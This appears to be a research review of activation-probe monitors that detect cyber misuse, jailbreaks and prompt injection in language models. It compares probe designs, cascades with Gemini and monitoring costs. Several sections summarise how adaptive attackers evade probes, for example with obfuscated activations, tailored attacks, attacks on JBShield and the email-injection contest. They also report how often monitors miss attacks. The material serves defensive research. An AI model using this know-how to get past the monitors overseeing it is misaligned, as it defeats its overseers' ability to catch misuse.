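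An **attention probe** gives each token both a value, $v \cdot y_j$, and an importance, $q \cdot y_j$. It then takes an average in which important tokens count for more:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

Suppose the harmful tokens in the example have an importance of 8 and the harmless ones 0. Each harmful token then counts about 2,981 times as much as a harmless one. In the 40-token prompt, the harmful tokens get 99.97% of the total weight, and the score is almost 6. In the long prompt, they get only 6%, and the score is −1.5.

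An importance of about 9.6 would be enough to bring the long prompt's score up to 0. But if a probe is trained only on short prompts, increasing the importance from 8 to 9.6 barely improves its performance in training, because the harmful tokens in those prompts already have nearly all the weight.

A **MultiMax probe** has no importance weights and uses only the highest value:

$$\text{score} = \max_j\,(v \cdot y_j)$$

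The harmful request now scores 6 no matter how much harmless text surrounds it. However, a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens, and a single high score among them is enough to cause a false alarm.

A **rolling-window probe** takes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest of these averages:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

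A harmful request that fills a window still scores 6, however long the prompt is. A single stray token has to outweigh the other nine in its window. Suppose a harmless prompt contains one token with a value of 6 and the usual importance of 0. The designs then give these scores:

| Probe | Short attack | Long attack | Long harmless prompt with one stray token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
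| Attention | 6.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| MultiMax | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Rolling window | 6.0 | 6.0 | −1.2 |

Only the rolling-window probe classifies all three correctly with a threshold of 0. It could still raise a false alarm if the stray token had high importance as well as a high value. Anthropic's probe smooths its scores over 16 tokens for a similar reason. McKenzie and colleagues had already used the highest average over a window, without the attention weights.

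None of these probes needs to store the activations of a whole prompt. An attention probe, for example, can keep a running average $A$ and the total weight so far. When a new token with value $v_{n+1}$ arrives, it works out the new token's share of the total weight, $\beta_{n+1}$, and updates the average:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}(v_{n+1} - A_n)$$

### Results on long prompts

The results closely match the example. The last column shows an overall error that combines all nine test sets and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts.

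| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

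The percentages are consistent with a test of 231 long attacks, in which the averaged linear probe caught 2 and the selected rolling-window probe caught 224. MultiMax caught nearly all of them but raised too many false alarms. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long ordinary prompts.

The attention probe missed most of the attacks and flagged none of the 812 long ordinary prompts, according to the table in Kramár and colleagues' paper. But they describe the probe's problem on long prompts as too many false alarms.

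The second row uses a smoothing method from an earlier Anthropic study. The researchers trained an averaged linear probe and added the moving average only after training. Anthropic's January probe is trained with smoothing and reads every layer of the model, so the 8.63% is weak evidence of how that probe would perform.

The results may also understate how well linear probes can perform. On a group of academic text-classification tasks, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for a logistic regression from earlier work, which is also a linear probe. They attribute the gap to their training settings, which they had tuned for larger probes. Better training might have reduced the linear probe's errors on short prompts, but it would not have fixed the dilution on long ones.

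The plain attention probe did as well as any other design on those academic tasks, where the test data resembled the training data. This supports the view that its weakness comes from the change in input length between training and testing.

#### Chance and automated search

The researchers trained each design 100 times with different random starting weights and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. The design mattered much more than the starting weights, but the weights still made a difference. The best of the 100 attention probes had a test error of 1.8%, about half that of the one they kept, but they couldn't have identified it without looking at the test results.

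They then used resampling to estimate how often each design would win if they repeated the whole process. The selected probe beat the plain attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. It beat AlphaEvolve's design only 51% of the time, so the small differences among the leading probes are weak evidence that one is better than another.

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at MultiMax without being given that design. Its final design uses both the highest and lowest values across a prompt. The search included some long prompts when scoring candidates, which gave the final design an advantage over the rolling-window probe.

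#### Training on long prompts

The most direct remedy is to include long prompts in the training data. An attention probe trained this way had the lowest error of any probe in the study, but training cost 22 times as much.

Training on long prompts is resource-intensive mostly because of the data that has to be moved. If a model's vectors are as long as gpt-oss-120b's, the activations from one layer for a million-token prompt take up almost 6 GB at 16 bits per number. The researchers normally load all their training activations into the memory of the AI chips at once, but long prompts made that impossible, so they had to write software that moved batches in and out during training.

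A 22-fold increase may be acceptable for a company that trains one small probe and runs it on all its traffic, but it is a bigger obstacle for research that trains thousands of candidate probes, as the AlphaEvolve search did. The rolling-window probe gets most of the benefit without any long training prompts.

### The probe against prompted Gemini models

For comparison, the researchers gave each prompt to three Gemini models with written instructions for detecting cyber misuse. The next table gives the share of harmless inputs each detector flagged and the share of attacks it missed.

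| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short ordinary prompts, flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Long ordinary prompts, flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Short hard negatives, flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives, flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Short attacks, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Long attacks, missed | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
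| Multi-turn attacks, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Reworded requests, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| **Weighted error** | **2.64%** | **2.04%** | **2.21%** |

Flash had the lowest overall error, followed by Pro. The probe came close to both at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and it clearly beat Flash-Lite, which had an error of 3.71%.

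Kramár and colleagues also tested a version of the rolling-window probe whose final step takes the highest single-token score instead of the highest window score. In their table, its error is 2.50%, which is worse than both Flash and Pro, although they write that this probe outperforms all the language models.

The claim may be left over from an earlier stage, when a missed attack counted a fifth as much as it did later. With those weights, two other rolling-window probes did beat every Gemini model, with errors of 0.87% and 0.88% compared with 0.94% for Pro. But their thresholds were so high that they missed about 70% of the reworded requests. The researchers changed the weights because the probes were missing so many attacks.

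#### How the weights affect the result

The weighted error is not the share of prompts that a detector gets wrong. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5 and a false alarm on a hard negative 2. The totals in the table fit the formula

$$E = \frac{50\,F_{\text{ordinary}} + 2\,F_{\text{hard}} + 5\,M}{57}$$

where $F_{\text{ordinary}}$ and $F_{\text{hard}}$ are the average false positive rates on the two ordinary sets and the two sets of hard negatives, and $M$ is the average miss rate on the five sets of attacks.

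A detector that never flagged anything would have an error of 500/57, or 8.8%, barely worse than the linear probe with the moving average, at 8.63%. On this scale, 2.64% is a good result but some way from perfect.

Weighting ordinary traffic heavily makes sense for a public service, where attacks are rare, but it also lets a few prompts change the ranking. The 812 long ordinary prompts account for 44% of the total weight. Judging by the percentages, the probe flagged ten of them and Flash flagged six. That difference of four prompts accounts for more than a third of the gap between the two detectors.

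Several other test sets were small too. The results on multi-turn hard negatives are consistent with the probe flagging seven of 61 conversations and Flash flagging twelve.

#### What the comparison leaves open

The researchers trained the probe on labelled examples and chose its threshold to minimise the weighted error, but they gave the Gemini models only instructions. The models answered yes or no, so there was no threshold to adjust. The researchers also tried eight other sets of instructions, some revised after looking at mistakes, but none reduced both false alarms and missed attacks compared with the original.

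The study did not compare the probe with a text classifier trained on the same 3,175 examples, which leaves unclear how much the probe gained from reading activations. It mainly shows that a trained probe can perform nearly as well as a prompted model that costs much more to run, which is still useful to a company choosing between the two.

### Different attacks got past each detector

The detectors have similar totals but differ greatly in what they miss. The probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and Flash missed 8.7%, although the probe's training data included no jailbreaks. The probe missed 42% of reworded requests, while Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, about twice as many as Flash.

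One possible explanation is that many known jailbreaks add text to a harmful request but leave the request itself largely intact. A rolling-window probe checks for a short stretch that resembles a plain attack, so the added text doesn't necessarily affect it. A reworded request may not contain such a stretch, and a conversation that gradually becomes malicious may not either.

On reworded requests, the same model did better when the researchers asked it directly to judge the text than when they used a probe on its activations. This counts against the argument that activations should reveal a disguised request. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between what models could classify when asked and what probes detected.

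The activations may still have contained the information. The probe's training data included no reworded requests and only 41 multi-turn attacks. The probe also used activations from only one layer and had to work at one threshold.

How the probe combined tokens also made a large difference. When the researchers used the highest single-token score as the final score for the same rolling-window probe, it missed 23% of reworded requests and 22% of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 12.8% of short hard negatives, nearly twice as many as before. They preferred the version with windows because its results varied much less between training runs.

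Neither detector was robust, since even Flash missed one in five reworded requests. Each attack was also a single attempt, and a determined attacker can keep trying.

### A cascade with two thresholds

Because the probe and Flash make different mistakes, the researchers combined them. Their cascade uses a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases}\text{allow} & \text{if the probe's score is at most } \tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if the score is between } \tau_1 \text{ and } \tau_2\\ \text{flag} & \text{if the score is at least } \tau_2\end{cases}$$

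Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 3. The system allows a prompt that scores −4 and flags one that scores 5, both without running Flash. If a prompt scores 1, the system runs Flash and uses its classification instead of the probe's score.

The upper threshold makes a confident false alarm from the probe final, whereas in Anthropic's cascade the text classifier can still overrule it.

#### Choosing the thresholds

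To find the best pair of thresholds, the researchers start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model, then work out where the probe could take over:

1. Sort the prompts by the probe's score.
2. Starting from the lowest score, calculate how the total error would change if the system allowed the first $k$ prompts without asking the language model.
3. Starting from the highest score, calculate how the error would change if the system flagged the first $k$ prompts without asking.
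4. Choose the best stopping point at each end. The two stopping points are the thresholds.

For the low end, the change in error is

$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\ell_i^{\text{allow}} - \ell_i^{\text{model}}\right)$$

where $\ell_i^{\text{allow}}$ is the weighted error from allowing prompt $i$ and $\ell_i^{\text{model}}$ is the weighted error from following the language model's decision.

This change can be negative. Suppose the 1,000 lowest-scoring prompts include two attacks, and Flash would catch both but also flag five ordinary prompts by mistake. Allowing all 1,000 without calling Flash adds two missed attacks and removes five false alarms. Since a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, the total error falls, and the system also makes 1,000 fewer calls to Flash.

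The same calculation can find the lowest error for a given budget. The best policy may then be partly random, such as sending a random half of the prompts in a certain range to Flash. The researchers prove that the policy with the lowest error overall never needs randomness. They also prefer fixed thresholds because an attacker could resubmit a prompt until a random system let it through.

#### Results

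The best cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower error than either detector alone. It sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, though an appendix gives the share as about 3%. Even a cascade with roughly a fiftieth of Flash's running cost had a lower error than Flash.

The gain depends on which prompts go to Flash. If the system sent a random 8%, its expected error would be 0.92 × 2.64 + 0.08 × 2.04, or 2.59%, hardly better than the probe's 2.64%. The cascade does better because it sends Flash the prompts that the probe is least sure about and relies on the probe for the rest, including some that Flash would have got wrong. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse.

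The cascade's cost saving is much more certain than its improvement in accuracy over Flash, for which the evidence is fairly weak. The confidence intervals are wide, and they overlap for most of the settings that the researchers compared. The researchers also chose the best settings by trying different thresholds on the test data, which makes the lowest error look slightly better than it would be on new data.

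Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every cost level, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's written reasoning, which made Pro look cheaper than it is.

### Probes in Gemini products

Kramár and colleagues report that Google has successfully deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. They do not describe how those probes perform on live traffic, so the study has no equivalent of Anthropic's month-long trial. The deployed probes may also differ from the ones in the tables.

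In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe Google's more recent safeguards in broader terms, covering the model it released to the public in October. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report on that post by Punto Informatico, three layers of protection against jailbreaks work in real time. Google first analyses the request and the context of the conversation. Specific "internal components" then detect harmful inputs that look harmless, and continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning can stop a conversation that becomes a problem.

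The internal components could well be activation probes, since such probes are meant to catch harmless-looking inputs, but Punto Informatico does not identify them as probes. Google also built a separate real-time monitor to detect AI agents acting against their instructions. It works from text, using the agent's actions and written reasoning.

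## Attackers who know about the detector

Google DeepMind's test sets did not include attacks tailored to the probes. But an attacker may learn that a service monitors activations and look for requests that its detector misses. Researchers call such a person an adaptive attacker. The damage an adaptive attacker does depends on what they can see and control.

### What an attacker may have

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers by how much they know about a system and what they control. An attacker may know only that a detector exists, or may also know its design and threshold. An attacker with query access can send prompts and see the results, which include the detector's decisions if the service visibly blocks whatever it flags. Someone with the model's weights can run a private copy and read the same activations the detector does, while an attacker who controls training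 can influence which activations the model produces.

| How the model is supplied | Knowledge of the detector | Queries | Weights | Control of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted, weights secret | whatever the developer publishes | yes, and the developer can count them | no | little, unless the developer offers fine-tuning |
| Hosted, weights public | whatever the host publishes | yes, plus private tests on a copy | yes | only of the attacker's own copy |
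| From an untrusted source | the supplier may have to guess | unlimited before delivery | yes | full |

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave the detector out, so monitoring is useful only when someone else hosts the model. Even then, the attacker can test attacks on a private copy, and the host sees only the final attempt. Keeping the weights secret makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, because attacks found on open-weight models can also work on closed ones, as NIST points out.

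In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that attackers with enough access could evade supervised probes, anomaly detectors and detectors based on sparse autoencoders. They also found that attackers with full control of training could hide backdoors.

Tests that give attackers this much access are a worst case for a company that keeps its weights secret. Anthropic's red-teamers, who found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, could attack only through the finished service. For a company that hosts an open-weight model, the same tests are fairly realistic.

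### A probe that lost half its recall

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, built a probe to detect prompt injections and then attacked it. To choose a layer, they used activation patching on Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers. In cases where the model had obeyed an injected instruction, they replaced its last-token activation with the average from cases where it had resisted. This had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it made the model resist 92% of the time.

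Layer 24 was also the best of the three tested layers for detection. The probe's AUROC was 0.993 at layer 24, 0.888 at layer 1 and 0.892 at layer 36. The harmless prompts in this test were 100 questions that used the vocabulary of attacks. The layer 1 probe caught only 13% of attacks with altered spelling, while the layer 24 probe caught all of them, so the layer 24 probe was using more than surface wording. An off-the-shelf text classifier had an AUROC of 0.709, but it had not been trained on the same examples as the probe.

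Wen and colleagues then tested attacks tailored to the probe, giving the attacker full access to the model and the detector. At the thresholds used, both detectors flagged 5% of harmless prompts.

| Detector | Recall, ordinary attacks | Recall, attacks tailored to the probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe at layer 24 | 100% | 48% |
| Text classifier | 63% | 60% |

These attacks were not tailored to the text classifier, so its steady recall does not show that text classifiers are more robust. Attacks that targeted it might have lowered its recall as much as these lowered the probe's. The figures are also consistent with a test of only 40 attacks, in which the number caught by the probe fell from 40 to 19 and the number caught by the text classifier fell from 25 to 24. Wen and colleagues recommend the probe as an additional signal rather than a defence on its own.

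### Detectors that use many layers

Other activation detectors have done much worse. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four existing detectors and their own, MTK, against attackers with full access. They used Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-7B, both from 2023, and set the thresholds to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts.

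| Detector | Signal | Recall, ordinary attack, Llama 2 | Recall, tailored attack, Llama 2 | Recall, tailored attack, Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiddenDetect | similarity to a refusal direction | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | boundaries around safe activations | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | small classifier on the last layer | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | gradients | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | nearest neighbours at every layer | 95% | 76% | 85% |

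MTK stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 from closest to farthest from the new prompt's activation. If the three closest stored prompts are harmful and the fourth is harmless, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 4. MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts to get one number per layer.

A harmless prompt usually has low ranks across the layers. A jailbreak's ranks tend to rise in some layers, where it resembles harmful requests, and fall again later. An anomaly detector fitted on the ranks of harmless prompts flags unusual sequences of ranks.

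MTK may have done better partly because an attacker has to make a prompt look normal at every layer. But MTK's ranks change in jumps, which makes them hard to attack with the usual optimisation methods, so the attackers in this test had to use an approximation. A better approximation might lower MTK's recall further. MTK's developers also designed the attack on it, and developers don't always find the best attack on their own work.

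JBShield's developers tested it against attackers who knew how it worked and reported that none succeeded on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) developed a stronger attack. The attack succeeded 46% of the time on average and 53% in its most successful setting. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples did not fix the problem.

Derya and Sunar propose a replacement that measures how closely a prompt's activations line up with the model's refusal direction at several layers and tokens. This gives 15 numbers, and the detector flags a prompt if their Mahalanobis distance from normal is too large. Using so few numbers makes a small shift much easier to see. A shift of 5 standard deviations in one direction adds about 25 to the squared distance. That increase is too small to notice with 4,096 entries, but it stands out with 15, because the squared distance then has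 a standard deviation of only about 5.5.

The new detector had an AUROC of 0.99 against the attack that broke JBShield, but this was the easier test because that attack targeted a different detector. When attackers had full knowledge of the new detector, their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. Derya and Sunar suggest that attackers struggle to stop the model from refusing while keeping its refusal signal normal, because the two goals conflict. If they are right, the detector should be hard to evade for as long as refusal depends on that signal, but so far only its developers have tested it.

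*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026), a study of probes on the first few tokens of the reply, reported tests with detector-aware attacks in June. In November, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code had left the empirical results unsupported, so they can't add to this evidence. Mitra still stands by a theoretical argument that a defence that acts only when the activation at one layer lies outside a region it treats as harmless can't stop an attack whose activation lies inside that region. This is close to true by definition, and it doesn't show how hard such attacks are to find.

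### Different blind spots

A text classifier tends to fail when the wording looks innocent or unfamiliar. A probe can still work on such text if the protected model understands it. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), probes caught 97% to 100% of encoded harmful requests, while prompted language models caught 46% to 100% and a text moderation filter caught almost none. The study did not test attackers who adapt to the probe.

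A probe depends on how the protected model processes a request. If a jailbreak makes the model process a harmful request as a harmless one, the probe may miss it, while a separate text classifier may still detect it. This could be an example of what happened with Google DeepMind's reworded requests, which got past the probe about twice as often as they got past Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The best evidence on combining detectors comes from a public contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Participants wrote emails meant to trick an AI assistant into sending a message its user had not asked for. They knew which defences they faced and got feedback on every attempt. In the main phase, 292 teams made about 371,000 submissions.

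The defences included Microsoft's Prompt Shield (a text classifier), a prompted language model that acted as a judge, and TaskTracker, a linear probe on the change in a model's activations when it reads outside text. In one scenario with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, of the teams that tried, 60% eventually beat the text classifier, 44% beat the probe and 32% beat the judge. Only 17% beat all three combined with another defence that marked outside text.

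Abdelnabi and colleagues later reran the detectors on 25,323 emails that had made the assistant call its email tool. The text classifier caught 60% of them, and TaskTracker caught 76% using activations from Phi-3 and 88% using activations from Phi-4, a newer model. If two detectors made independent mistakes, the share of emails both missed would equal the product of their miss rates. Comparing the actual share with that product shows how much their mistakes overlapped.

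| Pair of detectors | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier and Phi-3 probe | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Text classifier and Phi-4 probe | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3 probe and Phi-4 probe | 2.8% | 7.3% |

The text classifier and the Phi-3 probe made nearly independent mistakes, but both probes missed the same attack about 2.6 times as often as independence would predict. Adding a second probe therefore helped less than its own recall would suggest. The two probes still did slightly better together than either did with the text classifier, because the text classifier was so weak. The judge alone caught 99.4% of attacks, so combining it with other detectors could add little.

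These figures may be optimistic, since a participant who faced only the text classifier had no reason to avoid the probe. An attacker who had to evade both at once would look for weaknesses they share. However, attacks that evade detection seem to be less effective. Among the emails that the contest's defences detected, 19% made the assistant call the tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected.

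Performance also depends on how the detectors are connected. Based on Wen and colleagues' figures, a cascade that used the probe at the same threshold could catch at most 48% of the tailored attacks, because the probe would let the rest through. If both detectors checked every prompt and either could raise the alarm, recall would be at least 60%, and about 79% if their misses were independent. However, this could produce up to twice as many false alarms and would require running a text classifier on all traffic. A cascade with a lower first threshold, like Anthropic's, lies between these two designs.

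### A monitor with a secret key

Keeping a probe's weights secret offers less protection than one might expect. Anyone with the model and some labelled examples can train a similar probe and prepare attacks against that. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, try to prevent this by changing the model so that the signal depends on a secret key. The method has four steps:

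1. Use the key to draw a random direction for each of several layers.
2. Fine-tune the model so that its activations point along these directions when a reply is harmful and the opposite way when it is harmless. The training also penalises changes to the model's word probabilities, so that its answers stay nearly the same.
3. For each token of a new reply, calculate the cosine similarity between the activation and the secret direction at each of these layers, and add them up. Call the total $c_t$.
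4. Average the totals over the reply, giving later tokens more weight, and flag the reply if the result passes a threshold.

For a reply of $n$ tokens, the average is

$$T = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} t\,c_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} t}$$

Suppose a reply has four tokens with totals of −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, weighted 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weighted sum is −0.2 + 0.2 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6, and dividing by the total weight of 10 gives 0.36. A plain average is 0.225. Giving later tokens more weight helps because harmful replies usually become more explicit as they go on.

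An attacker who knows the method can build a copy of the detector with a different key. But the keys are random directions, and two random directions are nearly orthogonal, so a prompt that evades the copy may not evade the original.

Aremu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with one family of automated attacks. The table gives the share of harmful replies that each monitor missed at a false positive rate of 1%.

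| Monitor | Ordinary attack | Attack prepared against a stand-in for the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

Preparing against a separately trained probe clearly helped the attacker against the ordinary probe. The watermark's 37% is an average over pairs of keys, and individual pairs ranged from 24% to 59%. Attackers who prepared against four keys at once did no better against a fifth, but only 16 prompts reached that test.

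The 37% miss rate probably overstates how well the watermark works. A secret key should stop preparation from helping an attacker, but it is not clear why preparation would make an attack worse. The prepared attacks also did worse against both guard models, so the two columns may differ in other ways, such as how blatant the harmful replies were. An attacker can choose whichever attack works better, and in that case the watermark missed 68% and the next-best monitor, Qwen3Guard, missed 88%. The watermark still did better, but by much less than 37% against 79%.

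To add the watermark, the provider has to fine-tune the model, and scores on seven benchmarks changed by between +0.1 and −2.2 percentage points. If the key leaks, an attacker can prepare attacks against the real monitor.

Aremu and colleagues make no claims about attackers who can query the monitor. Each time a service blocks a flagged reply, it reveals a little about the key. The method therefore suits silent monitoring, where the provider reviews flagged replies later without the user noticing, but this lets the first harmful replies through.

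### Query limits, new probes and closed accounts

In the email contest, teams that eventually succeeded first failed an average of 89 times against the text classifier, 159 times against the probe and 506 times against the judge. They faced no penalty for failing, but a real service can limit attempts. If each attempt against the probe had a 1 in 160 chance of success, an attacker limited to 20 attempts would have about a 12% chance of succeeding. Using ten accounts, for a total of 200 attempts, would raise that to about 71%.

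Real attackers vary more than this. The standard deviation for the probe was 519 attempts, over three times the average. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the two would be about equal. Some teams must have succeeded quickly, and a limit would do little to stop them or anyone who can practice on a private copy of the model.

Random checks could make repeated attempts riskier. Suppose a service with a cascade also sent a random 1% of the traffic its probe had cleared to the text classifier. After the probe had cleared 160 attempts, there would be an 80% chance that the classifier had checked at least one. The checks could only add alarms, so an attacker would gain nothing by resubmitting a prompt in the hope of a different random outcome.

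Providers can also refit a probe after an attack, which works best when the new training data contain something the old data lacked. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, a probe trained only on plain text generalised poorly to encoded requests, but adding one family of codes to the training data greatly improved its detection of others. Refitting on more of the same data is less promising. JBShield remained vulnerable after being refitted this way, and Aremu and colleagues argue that retraining any probe produces the same direction again.

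A provider might get around this by forcing each new probe to use a different direction. The cipher study found at least 100 directions at right angles to one another that each separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. A provider could in principle switch between them, but the study did not test whether switching would stop an adaptive attacker.

Closing accounts penalizes failed attempts, but harmless users also accumulate false alarms. Suppose a service wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, about the most that Anthropic's trial allows for. A harmless user with 2,000 exchanges a year would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, so closing accounts after a single flag would be unacceptable. If false alarms were random, only 0.4% of such users would be flagged five or more times in a year.

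However, false alarms are concentrated among certain users. A security engineer or a biology student who asks similar questions every week could quickly collect five flags. Their flag record may look much like a patient attacker's, so someone needs to read the flagged conversations before closing the account.

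## The cost of activation monitoring, with Goodfire's monitors as the example

Running a monitor costs money, as does reading the conversations it flags. A service has to run its monitor on every exchange, including the harmless ones that make up nearly all of its traffic, so a fraction of a cent per exchange soon adds up. Josh Engels, who helped write Google DeepMind's study of Gemini probes, thinks a language model is usually better than a probe for classification. The first exception he lists is efficiency, when the probe uses the activations of a model that is already running.

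### Operations per token

For each token, a linear probe on all layers needs one multiplication and one addition per number in the activations. A text classifier needs about the same for each of its own weights. For a guarded model with $L$ layers of width $d$ and a text classifier with $N$ weights, the counts per token are

$$\text{probe} \approx 2Ld, \qquad \text{text classifier} \approx 2N$$

The second formula leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, so it slightly understates the text classifier's compute.

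Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for Gemma 3 4B used as a text classifier. They assume that the larger model has 46 layers and a width of 4,096, but its configuration, as quoted by a user on Hugging Face, gives 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The 46 may come from the older Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers according to Hugging Face's copy of its configuration, though its width is 4,608.

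With the right dimensions, the counts are:

| Computation | Operations per token |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B processing the exchange | 54 billion |
| Gemma 3 4B as a text classifier | 8 billion |
| Probe on all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B | 667,000 |
| Probe on one layer | 10,752 |

The correction increases the probe's compute by 77% but hardly changes the comparison with the text classifier. The text classifier adds 15% to the compute needed to run the larger model, while the all-layer probe adds about 0.001%. A probe on one layer needs about 740,000 times fewer operations than the text classifier, close to the millionfold reduction that McKenzie and colleagues report for their probes.

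An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared how well different detectors perform and how much compute they use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes and text classifiers on the same prompts about biological weapons, then estimated each detector's compute as a percentage of the guarded model's. A probe with a moving average used about 0.1%, and its performance fell between that of text classifiers using 2% and 9%. They also retrained a copy of the guarded model's last layer as a classifier, which used about 4% and did slightly better than a text classifier using 25%.

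The 0.1% and 4% figures are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the dimensions of its models confidential. Some of the attacks in the test came from red-teamers who had been working against other classifiers, and the researchers warn that probes might compare less well if attackers targeted them directly.

### Goodfire's prices

Few companies publish what a probe costs to run, and operation counts alone don't determine the price. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published the cost of its monitors on Kimi K3 in October 2026. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Baseten's *Kimi K3 and the open frontier*.

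| Monitor | Per million exchanges | Per exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goodfire's probes | $185 | 0.02 cents |
| Cheaper external monitor | $5,420 | 0.5 cents |
| Premium external monitor | $200,000 | 20 cents |

The cheaper external monitor costs 29 times as much as the probes, and the premium one about 1,100 times as much. These gaps are much smaller than the gaps in operation counts, so most of the $185 probably pays for something other than the probes' arithmetic.

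Goodfire reports that running four probes adds less than 2% to latency. Four probes that read every layer of Gemma 3 27B would add only about 0.005% to the model's operations, so the extra arithmetic is unlikely to explain a delay near 2%. Moving data is a more likely cause. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how easily a server slows down when it has to wait for activations to move from the GPU to ordinary memory.

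Goodfire reports that its monitors caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions and sent 5.5% of harmless ones to review. The monitors are therefore a first stage, and the total cost of monitoring includes the review that follows.

### How the share reviewed determines the bill

Cunningham and colleagues give the cost of a two-stage system in their earlier study as

$$C = c_{\text{probe}} + f \cdot c_{\text{reviewer}}$$

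Here $f$ is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. They leave attacks out of the calculation because attacks are a negligible share of real traffic. With Goodfire's prices, a million exchanges would cost:

| Share reviewed | Probes and cheaper monitor | Probes and premium monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $190 | $385 |
| 1% | $239 | $2,185 |
| 5.5% | $483 | $11,185 |
| 50% | $2,895 | $100,185 |

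Reviewing 5.5% of exchanges adds $11,000 with the premium monitor or about $300 with the cheaper one. Both sums are larger than $185, so Goodfire's price can't include either review.

With the premium monitor, review costs more than the probes once the system escalates more than about one exchange in 1,100. Halving the escalated share from 5.5% would save $5,500, while making the probes free would save only $185. An operator with an expensive reviewer can therefore afford a much larger probe if it raises fewer false alarms. Anthropic's roughly 40-fold saving also depended on escalating little of its traffic.

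The 5.5% rate may not apply to a particular service. Goodfire counted sessions, but its prices are per exchange, and a long session contains many exchanges. The rate also depends on the kind of traffic. Reflection AI's Iris probe flagged 2% of harmless security requests but only 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions. If 0.09% of a million exchanges were flagged, premium review would cost $180 instead of $11,000.

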